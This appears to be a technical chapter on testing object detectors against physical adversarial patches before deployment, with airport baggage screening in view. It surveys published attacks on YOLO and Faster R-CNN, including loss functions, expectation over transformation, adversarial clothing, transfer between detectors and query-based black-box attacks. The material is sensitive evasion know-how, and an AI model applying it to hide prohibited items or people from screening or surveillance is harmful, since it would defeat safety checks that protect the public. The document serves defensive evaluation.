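# Testing learned image classifiers for physical adversarial patches before deployment

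## Object detectors and the patches that make them miss things

An adversarial patch is a pattern optimised to make a learned vision system fail when the patch is in the scene. The best-known kind is a printed sheet. When a person holds it in front of their body, a surveillance camera's software stops drawing a box around them. The sheet is plainly visible to anyone nearby. Researchers have built such patches since 2017, and the results matter to anyone who plans to rely on vision software where people have a reason to get something past it.

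In airport screening, an automated prohibited items detection system (APIDS) uses a learned detector to mark prohibited items in scanner images of cabin baggage. The detector's output either assists a human screener or, under alarm-only screening, determines which bags a human examines at all.

Every experiment in this section used a camera. A camera records light coming off a surface, while an X-ray scanner records radiation that has passed through a bag, so testing a printed pattern in front of a camera is a different problem from testing an object inside a scanner. The camera experiments show how a learned detector can fail and how to measure the failure, but their failure rates do not apply to X-ray scanners.

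### From an image to an alarm

An image classifier returns one answer for a whole picture, usually a probability for each label on a fixed list. If the picture contains a banana and a notebook, one label still gets the highest probability. An object detector returns boxes around objects, each with a class label and a confidence score, and it can also return nothing. A classifier can therefore only mislabel what is in the picture, while a detector can also miss it entirely.

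Two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN, a common research target, first propose regions that may contain an object and then label each region. Single-shot detectors, such as the YOLO ("You Only Look Once") family, produce boxes and labels in one pass. The steps of detection are easiest to follow in YOLO v2, which Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues attacked in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018).

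YOLO v2 divides the image into a grid of 19 by 19 cells and proposes five boxes for each cell, which makes 1,805 candidate boxes whatever the picture shows. Each candidate has a position, a size, a box confidence (the probability that the box contains any object) and a probability for each of 80 classes. The software multiplies the box confidence by the probability of the most likely class and discards the candidate if the product is below a threshold. Several of the remaining boxes often surround the same object, so a step called non-maximum suppression keeps the highest-scoring box and deletes the ones that overlap heavily with it.

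Newer detectors can work without non-maximum suppression, the step that removes duplicate boxes. *YOLO26* (2026), an analysis of the YOLO family, lists YOLOv10, from 2024, as a version that does. According to *Ultralytics YOLO26* (2026), most detectors built on convolutional networks still use the step, and YOLO26 has two outputs. One skips the step and gives at most 300 detections per image, while the other uses it and is slower but typically a little more accurate. With either output, the detector reports an object only if its score passes a threshold. The new design may change how many boxes a pattern has to suppress, and tests on older detectors cannot show whether it does.

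An object detector reports a detection when its confidence score is above a chosen number, called the alarm threshold. Lowering the threshold gives more false alarms and fewer misses, and raising it does the reverse. In *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, Lee and Kolter (2019) tested the same unattacked YOLOv3 model on the same images at three thresholds. Its mean average precision (mAP, a summary of how many objects a detector finds and how many of its detections are right) was 55.4% at a threshold of 0.001, 50.3% at 0.1 and 40.9% at 0.5.

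To hide an object, an attacker only has to lower its score below the threshold, not erase it from the network's computations. Suppose a box around a knife has a box confidence of 0.9 and a class probability of 0.8. The product is 0.72, so a system with a threshold of 0.4 raises an alarm. If a pattern in the scene lowers the box confidence to 0.45, the product drops to 0.36 and the alarm disappears, although the network still gives "knife" as the most likely class and a system with a threshold of 0.1 would still report it. One remaining box above the threshold is enough for an alarm, so the pattern has to lower the score of every candidate box that covers the object. For this reason, Eykholt and colleagues optimised against the highest stop-sign score anywhere in the grid.

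### Adversarial examples and patches

Patches grew out of the earlier discovery of adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered so that a model gets them wrong. For a classifier f and an image x, Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues (2023), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems*, give the usual formal problem as finding the smallest change δ such that f(x + δ) ≠ f(x). The size of δ can be measured as the number of altered pixels, the Euclidean distance between the two images, or the largest change to any single pixel. In the classic cases, a human cannot see the difference.

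Researchers still disagree about why adversarial attacks work. Guesmi and colleagues report Goodfellow's explanation that networks behave almost linearly in a space with a huge number of dimensions, so tiny changes to many pixels add up to a large change in the output. Another explanation is that the training data cover too few of the features that appear in deployment. Testers can work without knowing the cause, but without knowing it, nobody can inspect a trained detector and declare it free of the problem on theoretical grounds.

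Unlike attacks that must keep changes small, a patch attack can alter one region of an image in any way, but nothing outside it. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) introduced the idea with a sticker that made a classifier report "toaster". They optimised it over many images, with random positions, sizes and rotations, so that it would work in scenes the attacker had never seen. They also pointed out that a model hardened against faint, image-wide changes may have no protection against a conspicuous local one, and that many systems run with no human checking each input, which gives the attacker little reason to be subtle.

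### What the attacker wants

*Seeing isn't Believing* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes two kinds of attack on detectors. A hiding attack is meant to make the detector miss an object that is present, while an appearing attack is meant to make it report an object of the attacker's choice where there isn't one. Eykholt and colleagues call much the same pair "disappearance" and "creation", and they also mention relabelling, in which the box stays and the label changes.

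Hiding an object and changing its class are not always easy to separate in practice. In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) tried to hide people, but when they minimised the class score, the patch tended to make the detector assign the person to another class. One patch looked like a teddy bear to both the detector and people. Minimising the box confidence instead avoided this change of class.

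For baggage screening, the hiding attack matters most because a miss raises no alarm, and if humans examine only the bags that the software flags, nobody can catch the error. A false detection delays a bag while someone looks at it and finds nothing. An attacker who could produce false detections in bulk might clog a checkpoint, and Eykholt and colleagues mention denial of service as a use for their creation attack on road-sign detectors, but the staff would notice that something was wrong. A detector that mistakes one prohibited item for another still stops the bag, but if it mistakes the item for something harmless, the bag goes through, and a test counts that as a miss.

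### What the attacker knows and can touch

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model, including its weights, and can compute exactly how each pixel of the patch affects the score. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't have the model, but can build or borrow a different one, called a surrogate, and use it to compute a patch that may also work on the target. Transfer is how well a patch computed on one model works against another. An attacker who can submit images to the target and read its outputs can train the surrogate to imitate it.

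The intermediate term "grey-box" is best avoided unless a test report defines it, because papers use it differently. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (Wei, Tang and colleagues, 2022) uses it for an attacker who knows the model's structure and can query it but lacks the parameters. Guesmi and colleagues use it for transfer attacks. In March 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a shared terminology, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, which sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It has separate sections on white-box evasion, black-box evasion and transferability.

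How well patches transfer to other detectors varies too much to assume an answer. Eykholt and colleagues optimised a stop-sign poster against YOLO v2 and filmed it. Indoors, YOLO v2 failed to report the sign in 85.6% of frames, and Faster R-CNN, which was not used in the optimisation, failed in 85.9%. Outdoors, the figures were 72.5% and 40.2%. The two detectors' rates are not strictly comparable, because the Faster R-CNN implementation had a default threshold of 0.8, while YOLO v2 was run at 0.1. A sign that Faster R-CNN scored at 0.7 therefore counted as missed. Zhao and colleagues reported success rates of up to 90% indoors and 72% outdoors on models they had not used in the optimisation. Thys and colleagues found that their patches did not transfer well to Faster R-CNN.

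A black-box test may not be enough for a checkpoint detector, even though an outsider is unlikely to hold its weights. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) gives two reasons for working white-box, and both seem to me to apply to any pre-deployment test.

An attacker may reverse-engineer a close approximation of the model, and anyone building defences has to know what a strong adversary can do. Both points apply to testing before deployment. A failed transfer attack may only mean that the tester picked a poor surrogate.

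An attacker's access to the scene matters as much as their access to the model. In a digital attack, the attacker edits the image file after the sensor has produced it, which requires control of the camera or the data pipeline. In a physical attack, they can only change the scene itself. Wei and colleagues divide a physical attack into four steps: compute the pattern, manufacture it, capture it with a sensor, and test whether the captured version still defeats the model. The pattern can lose its effect during manufacture, because printers cannot reproduce every colour, or during capture, because distance, angle and poor light blur the details that the attack depends on.

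An attacker can alter something other than the target object. In *The Translucent Patch*, Zolfi, Kravchik and colleagues (2020) stuck a mostly transparent pattern onto the camera lens, and the detector missed stop signs but still found most other objects. That attack requires access to the sensor, for example through the supply chain, whereas a passenger controls only what is in the bag. A test plan should state which of these two attackers it covers.

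### The first attacks, 2017 to 2019

The founding experiments targeted image classifiers of the mid-2010s and early detectors such as YOLO v2, YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN. Their results do not estimate how a detector on sale in 2026 would perform, but they are still worth knowing because researchers made some instructive mistakes in the published work.

Brown and colleagues photographed a banana on a table, and a standard classifier labelled the image "banana" with 97% confidence. When they put the printed sticker next to the banana, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence. An ordinary picture of a toaster, used as a control, was much less effective in their digital tests, so the effect came from the optimised pattern and not simply from adding a toaster to the scene. They argued that a classifier must pick one label per image and so learns to detect the most conspicuous item, and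 that the sticker is more conspicuous to the network than any real object. They therefore expected that a detector would draw a box labelled "toaster" around the patch, with no effect on its detections in the rest of the image.

In a 2017 paper, Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, and a classifier labeled it as the sign they had chosen in 100% of laboratory images and 84.8% of video frames from a moving car. However, the classifier received pictures already cropped to the sign, so a car could use it only with a detector that found the sign first.

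Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) made this objection and then tested it in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*. They ran the published images and videos through YOLO and Faster R-CNN, and both detectors found the altered signs about as well as the real ones. They argued that close cropping had removed most of the effect of distance and angle. A detector has to find its own box and never places it exactly, so the pattern appears in a slightly different position each time. The pattern would have to work despite those shifts as well as changes in scale and light. They said that there was no evidence of a physical pattern that could fool a detector and gave some decent reasons why there might never be one, but they did not claim that detectors were immune.

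The evidence arrived within a year. In their 2018 paper Eykholt and colleagues first found much what Lu and colleagues would have predicted: the perturbations stopped working when the sign moved to another part of the image. So they placed and rotated the sign at random during the optimisation, and the resulting posters and stickers hid it from YOLO v2 in most of the frames they filmed. The obstacle had been real, but it was an obstacle to one method of attack. A detector that survives a given set of patches has shown only that it survives those patches, and an evaluator who reports a pass ought to say how hard the attack tried. (The 2018 work has its own gap, which the authors acknowledge: they attacked the detector in isolation, and a complete driving system would combine many frames before it acted.)

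In 2019, Thys and colleagues tested a patch that a person holds in front of the body to avoid detection. People vary in appearance more than stop signs do. The study measured how many people the detector still found at an alarm threshold of 0.4. With no patch, the figure was 100% by construction, because the study used the same detector's output as the correct answer. A control patch of random noise reduced it to 87.14%, so covering part of a person lowers detection whatever the pattern. The best optimised patch reduced it to 26.46%. In these tests, software pasted the patches into photographs. For the printed version, Thys and colleagues give no failure rate, only video footage and their judgement that it works quite well if the person holds it in the right place.

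A few months later Lee and Kolter showed that the patch need not cover its target. They pasted one at random positions into test images and optimised it to disrupt every detection at once. The mAP of YOLOv3 fell from 40.9% to 7.2% at a threshold of 0.5, and from 55.4% to 13.8% at 0.001. Brown and colleagues had expected a patch not to affect the other objects in a detector's view. That may well hold for the patch they had in mind, which was built to look like a toaster, but it does not hold for one optimised to suppress everything else. When the patch was printed and shown to a webcam, the effect was weaker for objects far from it, and the patch failed to suppress detections that were confident enough. A test that places the patch only on the target object would miss this kind of failure.

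## How a patch that hides objects is computed

Training a detector means gradually adjusting its weights until it makes few errors on a set of images. Computing a patch uses much the same software, but the weights stay fixed and the attacker adjusts the patch's pixels to make the detector fail. Anyone who can train a detector, including the people who test it, can therefore compute a patch against it.

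### The loop

Thys and colleagues published a version of the procedure that later papers still use as a baseline. It runs as follows.

1. The software runs the detector on a collection of photographs and stores the boxes that it returns around people.
2. It fills the patch with random pixel values.
3. It pastes the patch into every photograph, at the same place relative to each stored box, with small random changes of angle, size and brightness.
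4. It runs the detector on the altered photographs and computes a loss, a single number that gets smaller as the patch gets better at hiding people.
5. It works backwards through the network (backpropagation) to find how a small change to each pixel of the patch would change the loss.
6. It moves every pixel slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, and returns to step 3.

The detector supplies the boxes in step 1, so nobody has to label images. An attacker with footage from a particular site could use it directly. Thys and colleagues presume that a patch made from such footage would work better than one made from generic photographs, but they did not test this.

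Step 5 works only if every operation between the patch and the score has a derivative that software can compute. Software can't compute derivatives through a physical printer or camera, so the attacker replaces them with a simulation. The simplest simulation is the pasting in step 3. How much of the patch's effect carries over to the physical world depends on how good the simulation is, and an X-ray scanner would need a different simulation.

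The loop can also settle on a poor solution. Lee and Kolter ran theirs from five random starting points and kept the best patch. An evaluator who runs it once and gets a weak patch has learned little about the detector.

### The loss, term by term

The loss of Thys and colleagues has three parts:

L = α · NPS + β · TV + OBJ

OBJ is the highest box confidence anywhere in the image, so the loss follows whichever box is currently strongest.

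TV is the total variation, which measures how much neighbouring pixels differ. For a pixel p(i, j) in row i and column j, it compares the pixel with the one below and the one to the right:

TV = Σ √( (p(i, j) − p(i+1, j))² + (p(i, j) − p(i, j+1))² )

Speckled patterns have a higher total variation (TV) than smooth ones. Printers and distant cameras lose fine speckle first, so an attack that relied on it would work only on digital images.

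NPS is the non-printability score. For each pixel p it takes the distance to the nearest colour c in a set C of colours that a printer can produce, and adds these distances up:

NPS = Σ min |p − c|, with the minimum over all c in C

The weights α and β set how much attack strength the attacker will give up for a pattern that prints well. Thys and colleagues chose them by trial.

We can work through one step with a patch of four grey pixels. On a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the top row is 0.2 and 0.5, and the bottom row is 0.6 and 0.9. Suppose the printer can produce only 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and both weights are 0.1. Two candidate boxes cover the person, with confidences of 0.70 and 0.64.

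- NPS: the distances to the nearest printable grey are 0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0, which add up to 0.2.
- TV: the top-left pixel differs by 0.4 from the one below and by 0.3 from the one to its right, which gives √(0.16 + 0.09) = 0.5. The top-right pixel adds 0.4 and the bottom-left 0.3. The last pixel has no neighbour below or to the right and adds nothing. The total is 1.2.
- OBJ: the higher of the two confidences is 0.70.

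The loss is 0.02 + 0.12 + 0.70 = 0.84. Suppose that backpropagation gives a slope of 0.8 for both left-hand pixels and about zero for the other two. With a step size of 0.125, each left-hand pixel moves down by 0.1, so the patch becomes 0.1 and 0.5 in the top row and 0.5 and 0.9 in the bottom row. All four values are printable, so NPS is 0. TV rises slightly, to about 1.37. If the detector then scores the two boxes 0.55 and 0.60, OBJ is 0.60 and the loss is about 0.74.

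The loss has fallen, but the detector still reports the person at an alarm threshold of 0.4. The second box now has the higher score, so the next step will target it. A real run repeats this process thousands of times on a patch with tens of thousands of pixels.

How well a patch hides people depends heavily on which score it is computed to minimise. Thys and colleagues computed patches with three versions of the OBJ term, pasted them in digitally, and measured the share of people that YOLO v2 still found. The share was the 26.46% already mentioned when they minimised box confidence, 39.31% when they minimised the product of box confidence and class probability, and 77.58% when they minimised class probability alone. With the random-noise control, it was 87.14%. A tester who had tried only class probability would have measured a drop of about ten points from the control and might have called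 the detector fairly robust.

The score to optimise also depends on the detector. Faster R-CNN sorts regions into object classes and a "background" class, so *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) optimises the patch to push all the detector's boxes towards "background". Against YOLO v2, it minimises the highest score of any box labelled as a person.

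### Averaging over viewing conditions

A pattern optimised for one exact image tends to stop working when the camera moves. Lu and colleagues had made this objection to the early stop-sign attacks, and a general answer appeared the same year. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, proposed to optimise the average result over many random changes to the image, and named the method expectation over transformation (EOT). For a patch δ that hides objects, the problem becomes:

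minimise over δ: E( OBJ( A(δ, x, t) ) )

Here x is an image drawn at random from the training set, and t is a transformation drawn at random from a chosen distribution T. A applies t to the patch and places the result in x, and E is the average over all draws of x and t. The software cannot compute this average exactly, so at each step it draws a few transformations, computes the gradient for each and uses the mean.

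Athalye and colleagues designed the original version for classifiers. It maximised the probability of a wrong label chosen in advance, minus a penalty for visible differences from the normal object. Patch attackers usually drop the penalty, because they don't mind if people can see the patch.

Each kind of transformation stands for something that happens between the printer and the detector:

| Random change during optimisation | What it stands for |
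|---|---|
| Rotation | A sheet held at a tilt, or a tilted camera |
| Scaling | Distance from the camera |
| Shift in position | A patch that is not quite where the attacker meant it to be |
| Perspective distortion | A view from the side or from above |
| Brightness and contrast | Lighting and camera exposure |
| Added noise and blur | The sensor, poor focus and movement |
| Error in each colour channel | Inaccurate printing |
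| Rendering on a 3D model | An object that turns, or cloth on a moving body |

The range of each transformation matters as much as the choice of transformations. Thys and colleagues rotated their patch by up to 20 degrees each way, and Lee and Kolter by at most 10. If a detector still finds the object when one of these patches is rotated by 45 degrees, that shows little about how it would handle a patch optimised for that angle. A wider range also has a drawback, because Athalye and colleagues found that the more transformations a pattern had to withstand, the larger the alteration had to be.

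Because EOT averages the score over conditions, a patch can also do well on its training objective and still fail in some of the conditions it was meant for. Suppose the detection threshold is 0.4 and the conditions are face-on, tilted and dimly lit. Pattern A lowers the object's score to 0.05, 0.05 and 0.75, and pattern B lowers it to 0.35 in all three. EOT would select A for its lower mean (0.28 against 0.35), even though the detector still reports the object in dim light and B would hide it in every condition.

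Athalye and colleagues tested EOT on physical objects as well as on a computer. They 3D-printed a turtle with a surface pattern designed to be classified as a rifle, and photographed it 100 times from many angles. The classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 photographs, gave another wrong label in 16 and labelled it correctly in 2. For a baseball designed to be classified as an espresso, the figures were 59, 31 and 10. The classifier labelled the unaltered prints correctly every time. This is good evidence that the method works on physical objects, but the target was a classifier, which does not have to locate objects with bounding boxes as a detector does.

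### Patches away from the object

Thys and colleagues always pasted their patch at the centre of the person, and where it failed in their examples, it was usually off-centre. Lee and Kolter wanted a patch that would work anywhere in the scene, so they had no particular object's score to lower. They took the loss that the makers of YOLOv3 had used to train it, which grows when the detector misses or misplaces an object, and changed the patch to make that loss as large as possible:

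δ ← clip( δ + step · sign(gradient of the loss) )

The sign function changes every pixel value by the same small amount, up or down. The clip function keeps each value between 0 and 1, the valid range for an image.

DPatch, an earlier method from 2018, did not clip pixel values, so its patches contained values that no screen or printer can show. In digital tests at a confidence threshold of 0.001, unclipped DPatch cut the mAP of YOLOv3 from 55.4% to 9.21%. When Lee and Kolter added clipping to DPatch, the mAP fell only to 39.6%. Their own clipped patch reduced it to 13.8%. The unclipped result therefore overstated how well DPatch would work in print, although an attacker using a better loss could do more damage than the clipped DPatch result suggests.

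Lee and Kolter suspect that the fault lay in DPatch's training target, an output in which the patch itself is the detected object. The loss drops once the detector reports the patch with high confidence, even if it still reports everything else. In Lee and Kolter's version, every part of the image that contains a real object adds to the loss.

### Clothing

Rotation and scaling are enough for a sheet of cardboard, but a shirt wrinkles. To model this, Xu and colleagues filmed a person walking in a shirt printed with a checkerboard and tracked the corners of the squares from frame to frame. They then fitted a thin-plate spline, a formula for how a bendable sheet deforms when some of its points move. It gives the displacement of a point p = (φ, ψ), along one axis at a time:

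Δ(p) = a₀ + a₁φ + a₂ψ + Σ cᵢ · U(distance from p to control point i), where U(r) = r² log r

The first three terms shift and stretch the sheet as a whole, and the sum adds local bending around the tracked corners. During optimisation, the software bends the pattern in ways measured from real cloth before placing it on the person.

Xu and colleagues also replaced the non-printability score, because it was hard to weight and jumps in its value made optimisation difficult. They printed a palette of 960 colours on a shirt, photographed it and fitted a function that maps each intended colour to the printed one. The software passes every candidate pattern through this function, so the optimisation works on the colours that the camera will record.

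The results below are the share of video frames in which the detector missed the person wearing the pattern. The physical tests used printed shirts.

| Pattern | YOLO v2, digital | YOLO v2, physical | Faster R-CNN, digital | Faster R-CNN, physical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method of Thys and colleagues | 24% | 18% | 22% | 14% |
| Xu and colleagues, without bending | 48% | 37% | 34% | 26% |
| Xu and colleagues, with bending | 74% | 57% | 61% | 47% |

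Modelling how the cloth bends raised the miss rate on YOLO v2 by 20 percentage points in the physical test. A detector that looked safe against the first pattern, missing the wearer in 18% of frames, missed the wearer in more than half once the attacker had a better model of cloth. The alarm threshold was 0.7, which makes misses more likely than the 0.4 that Thys and colleagues used. The comparison also did not include a shirt with an ordinary loud print, so it does not separate the effect of the optimised pattern from that of an unusual shirt.

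The camera may not see a single pattern on the chest. The success rate of Xu and colleagues' pattern dropped sharply at a viewing angle of 30 degrees. *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2022) instead covers the whole garment in a repeating texture. Its method, toroidal cropping, treats the pattern as if its right edge joined its left and its top joined its bottom. At each step, the software selects a random piece of the pattern, which may cross these joins, and optimises it. Any part of the cloth that faces the camera should then work. The paper reports that T-shirts, skirts and dresses made from the printed cloth fooled person detectors from different angles.

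Later methods optimise the texture directly on a 3D model of a clothed person. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) describes a 2023 method that renders the model from different sides, places it against background photographs and adds thin-plate bending to the usual EOT changes.

In *AdvSerial*, Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026) extended this to video from cameras mounted high up. A system that tracks people from frame to frame can bridge a single missed frame, so they wanted the patch to cause long runs of misses. A miss is yes-or-no and has no useful gradient, so they replaced it with a smooth score, σ(β(τ − o)), where o is the box confidence, τ the alarm threshold, β a steepness setting and σ a curve that rises from 0 to 1. With τ = 0.5 and β = 10, a confidence of 0.3 gives 0.88 (nearly a miss) and a confidence of 0.7 gives 0.12. The loss gives extra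 weight to a frame that follows a run of misses, so a detection that breaks a long run adds more to the loss than an early one.

In the physical test, people wore the printed clothes in front of a surveillance camera, in ten videos. The detector was YOLOv5n, the model that Huang and colleagues had used to compute the texture, so this is a white-box result. It found people in ordinary clothes in every frame. With the texture, it found them 8.73% of the time when they stood still and 35.63% when they walked, since moving limbs cover and break up the pattern. The physical test did not include a garment with an unoptimised print for comparison. In their digital tests, which did include such controls, plain white, plain grey and random-noise patterns made YOLO v2 miss 13% to 17% of people, compared with 89.71% for the optimised texture.

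### Why a patch for one detector often fails on another

The loop lowers one particular network's score in whatever way works, so it will exploit both weaknesses that many detectors share and accidents of that network's weights. The training data also matter. One patch by Thys and colleagues came to resemble a teddy bear. It depended on the detector having a teddy-bear class, and they note that it transfers less well to models without one.

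Architecture seems to matter most for whether a texture made for one detector works on another. Huang and colleagues computed textures on five detectors and tested each one digitally on the others. A texture made for YOLOv5 hid people from YOLO v2 in 87.05% of cases, but textures made for YOLO models hid people from Faster R-CNN in only 3.81% to 29.90%. Transfer also differed by direction. Textures made for D-DETR, a transformer-based detector, hid people from YOLO models in about 74% of cases, while textures made for YOLO models hid people from D-DETR in 16.19% to 61.90%. Huang and colleagues attribute this to differences in how the detector families produce and learn their detections.

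The Faster R-CNN figures conflict with another result in the same paper, where a texture made for YOLO v2 reaches 79.24% on Faster R-CNN. Huang and colleagues don't reconcile the two, so neither is a safe estimate of transfer between those families.

They also tested seven earlier patches, all made for YOLO v2, on small YOLO models released between 2023 and 2025. The detectors still found 92% to 98% of the people with six of the patches. The seventh, the AdvSerial texture, cut the figure to 63.81% on YOLOv8n and 67.05% on YOLOv10n, but left it at 92.38% on YOLOv12n. The similar results for v8n and v10n suggest that YOLOv10 gained little protection from working without non-maximum suppression.

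The 92% to 98% does not show that newer detectors resist patches, because nobody had optimised those patches against them.

Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, tried to improve transfer by attacking several stages of the detector together. Their loss lowers the confidence of person boxes, reduces how well those boxes overlap the real person, and penalises overlap among the strongest boxes, which is meant to disrupt non-maximum suppression, the step that removes duplicate boxes. A fourth term keeps brightness and smoothness in a printable range. It is unclear why the third term should help, since minimising it spreads the boxes apart and so makes them more likely to survive the removal of duplicates. Nevertheless, in their digital test on YOLOv5, leaving out any one of the three attack terms weakened the patch.

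The main digital result is a grid of eight detectors tested against patches made on each of the eight. According to the accompanying text, the columns are the detectors under attack, but according to the grid's heading, they are the detectors used to make the patches. The numbers fit the text better. If the heading were right, a patch made for YOLO v2 would cut Faster R-CNN to an mAP of 1.15%, while a patch made for Faster R-CNN itself would cut it only to 28.40%, which is hard to believe. If the text is right, YOLO v2's mAP collapses under every patch, and Faster R-CNN keeps an mAP of between 32% and 44% under patches made on YOLO models.

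That is a large drop, because the clean score is 100% by definition, as it was for Thys and colleagues. But Yan and colleagues used no control patch, so part of the drop may come simply from the patch covering people. They also tested printed patches on people at three distances and three angles, with 20 trials for each combination. They describe high success rates, highest when the person faced the camera, but again had no control.

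### Several surrogates at once

If a patch tends to exploit weaknesses peculiar to one network, an attacker can compute it on several surrogate networks together. The loss becomes a weighted sum, Σ wₘ · Lₘ, where Lₘ is the loss on surrogate m and wₘ is its weight. A patch that lowers all the losses is more likely to exploit a weakness that the networks share.

Xu and colleagues trained a patch against two detectors, YOLO v2 and Faster R-CNN, and gave more weight to whichever one the patch was currently failing to fool, to improve its worst case. In digital tests, this patch hid the wearer from YOLO v2 in 53% of frames and from Faster R-CNN in 47%, compared with 60% and 32% when the detectors were weighted equally. Patches trained against one detector alone worked better on that detector (74% for YOLO v2 and 61% for Faster R-CNN) but rarely worked on the other (13% on YOLO v2 and 10% on Faster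 R-CNN). An attacker unsure which of the two is in use would therefore choose the combined patch.

In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) instead used an update rule that reduces the weight of detectors with a large loss, to keep the hardest one from dominating. The rule made little difference. Removing it raised mAP by less than half a point on each of the three detectors they tested.

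The main patch was computed on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN and tested digitally on the COCO dataset of everyday photographs. It reduced average mAP across three detectors to 28.32%, compared with 50.48% to 56.27% for white, grey and random-noise controls. Two of those detectors were the ones used to compute the patch, so only the third, a single-shot detector called SSD, tests transfer to an unseen model. SSD's mAP was 32.08% with the main patch, 37.47% with an earlier patch computed on YOLOv5 alone, and 52.07% with a plain white patch. The main patch's pattern therefore lowered SSD's mAP by about 20 points relative to the white patch, and the new method accounted for about five of those points.

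Zhu and colleagues also tried other pairs of surrogates. Oddly, a patch made without YOLOv5 weakened it more than one made with it: YOLOv5 kept 28.15% under a patch made on Faster R-CNN and SSD, but 33.09% under one made on YOLOv5 and SSD. An evaluator should expect to try several combinations, because the best one is hard to predict.

Leaving out the smoothness term weakened the patch mainly against Faster R-CNN, one of its two surrogates, whose mAP rose from 29.27% to 37.81%. The mAP of YOLOv5, the other surrogate, changed by less than two points. The mAP of SSD, the unseen detector, changed by a fraction of a point, so the term did not help transfer in this test. All these figures come from digital tests. For printed patches, Zhu and colleagues show photographs with the detector's boxes drawn in and describe the success rates as high, but give no figures.

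### Working from scores alone

An attacker who can submit images to the real detector and read its confidence scores can do without a surrogate. The software makes several copies of the patch, adds different random noise to each, and asks the detector for a score on every copy. If the copies with a brighter pixel in some spot tend to score lower, it makes that pixel brighter. In symbols:

δ ← δ + (step / M) · Σ rᵢ · εᵢ

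M is the number of copies, εᵢ the noise added to copy i, and rᵢ how far that copy lowered the object's score compared with the others. The weighted sum approximates the gradient that a white-box attacker would get from backpropagation. Each step takes M queries, so the number of queries measures the effort of the attack.

MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2026) describe an attack based on this method in *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection*. Their attack also uses earlier queries to find promising places for the patch, and it enlarges the patch only when progress stalls. They counted a success when the score of the image's most confident class fell by at least 0.25 and ended at or below 0.10. In digital tests, the attack succeeded on 77.5% of images with YOLOv5, 89.7% with Faster R-CNN and 59.1% with YOLOS, a transformer-based detector.

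These rates are limited evidence that the patches hide objects, for three reasons. An attack could count as a success even if the detector still reported the object under another name. In one example, a boat became a cat with a confidence of 0.92. Each patch was also made for and tested on a single image, unlike the reusable patches of Thys and colleagues, and the tests included no control patch.

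The number of queries the attack needs is also uncertain. MohajerAnsari and colleagues give the median on YOLOv5 as 49 in one place and 1,079 in another, and on Faster R-CNN as 8 and 177. In both pairs the larger number is exactly 22 times the smaller, plus one, so the smaller numbers seem to be counts of rounds of 22 queries each, and the larger ones the true query counts. They compare their 49 with about 110,000 for an earlier attack and claim a reduction of more than three orders of magnitude. With 1,079 the reduction is about a hundredfold, and the earlier attack produced a reusable patch. Even so, an attacker who can run the software in private can easily make a thousand queries, though that would be hard for someone who had to present a physical object each time.

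The physical test was a pilot with one printed patch, placed on bottles, under four conditions. YOLOv5 detected an object in all four. It classified the bottle as a chair in one condition and as a television in another. In the other two, it detected a bottle, with confidences of 0.41 and 0.81, but drew the box in the wrong place.

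## How to count a patch's success

Patch researchers define success in many ways, so percentages from two papers often measure different things. In the bottle test by MohajerAnsari and colleagues, for example, the patch succeeded four times out of four if success means any wrong output, but never if it means that the detector reports nothing.

### Hits, misses and false boxes

Software scores a detector by comparing the detector's boxes with the true boxes for each image, known as the ground truth. The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. It is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that do not overlap.

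*One Metric to Measure them All* (2020), a paper on evaluating detectors, describes the usual count. Each real object can match one detection that scores above the threshold and overlaps it enough, and if several do, the one with the highest score gets the match. A matched detection is a true positive (TP) and an unmatched detection is a false positive (FP). An object with no match is a false negative (FN), or miss. At an alarm threshold τ:

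miss rate(τ) = FN / (TP + FN)

recall(τ) = TP / (TP + FN) = 1 − miss rate(τ)

precision(τ) = TP / (TP + FP)

Thys and colleagues reported a recall of 26.46% for their best patch, which is a miss rate of 73.54%. They chose a threshold of 0.4, where the precision-recall curve for the unpatched images crossed the diagonal, and used it for every patch. An operator also has to set the threshold before knowing what an attacker will use, so a tester should not adjust it after seeing the results.

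### Average precision

Lowering τ step by step gives a series of recall and precision values, which form a curve. Average precision (AP) is the area under that curve:

AP = Σ (Rᵢ₊₁ − Rᵢ) · Pᵢ₊₁

Here Rᵢ and Pᵢ are the recall and precision at step i. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over all object classes, but its definition varies with the IoU required for a match. According to the survey *Deep Learning for Generic Object Detection* (2018), the older convention uses an IoU threshold of 0.5, while the COCO benchmark averages over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. A slightly misplaced box lowers the COCO figure more than the older one.

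Researchers use average precision (AP) to compare detectors without choosing a threshold. A checkpoint needs a specific threshold, and at that threshold AP can overstate or understate a patch's success.

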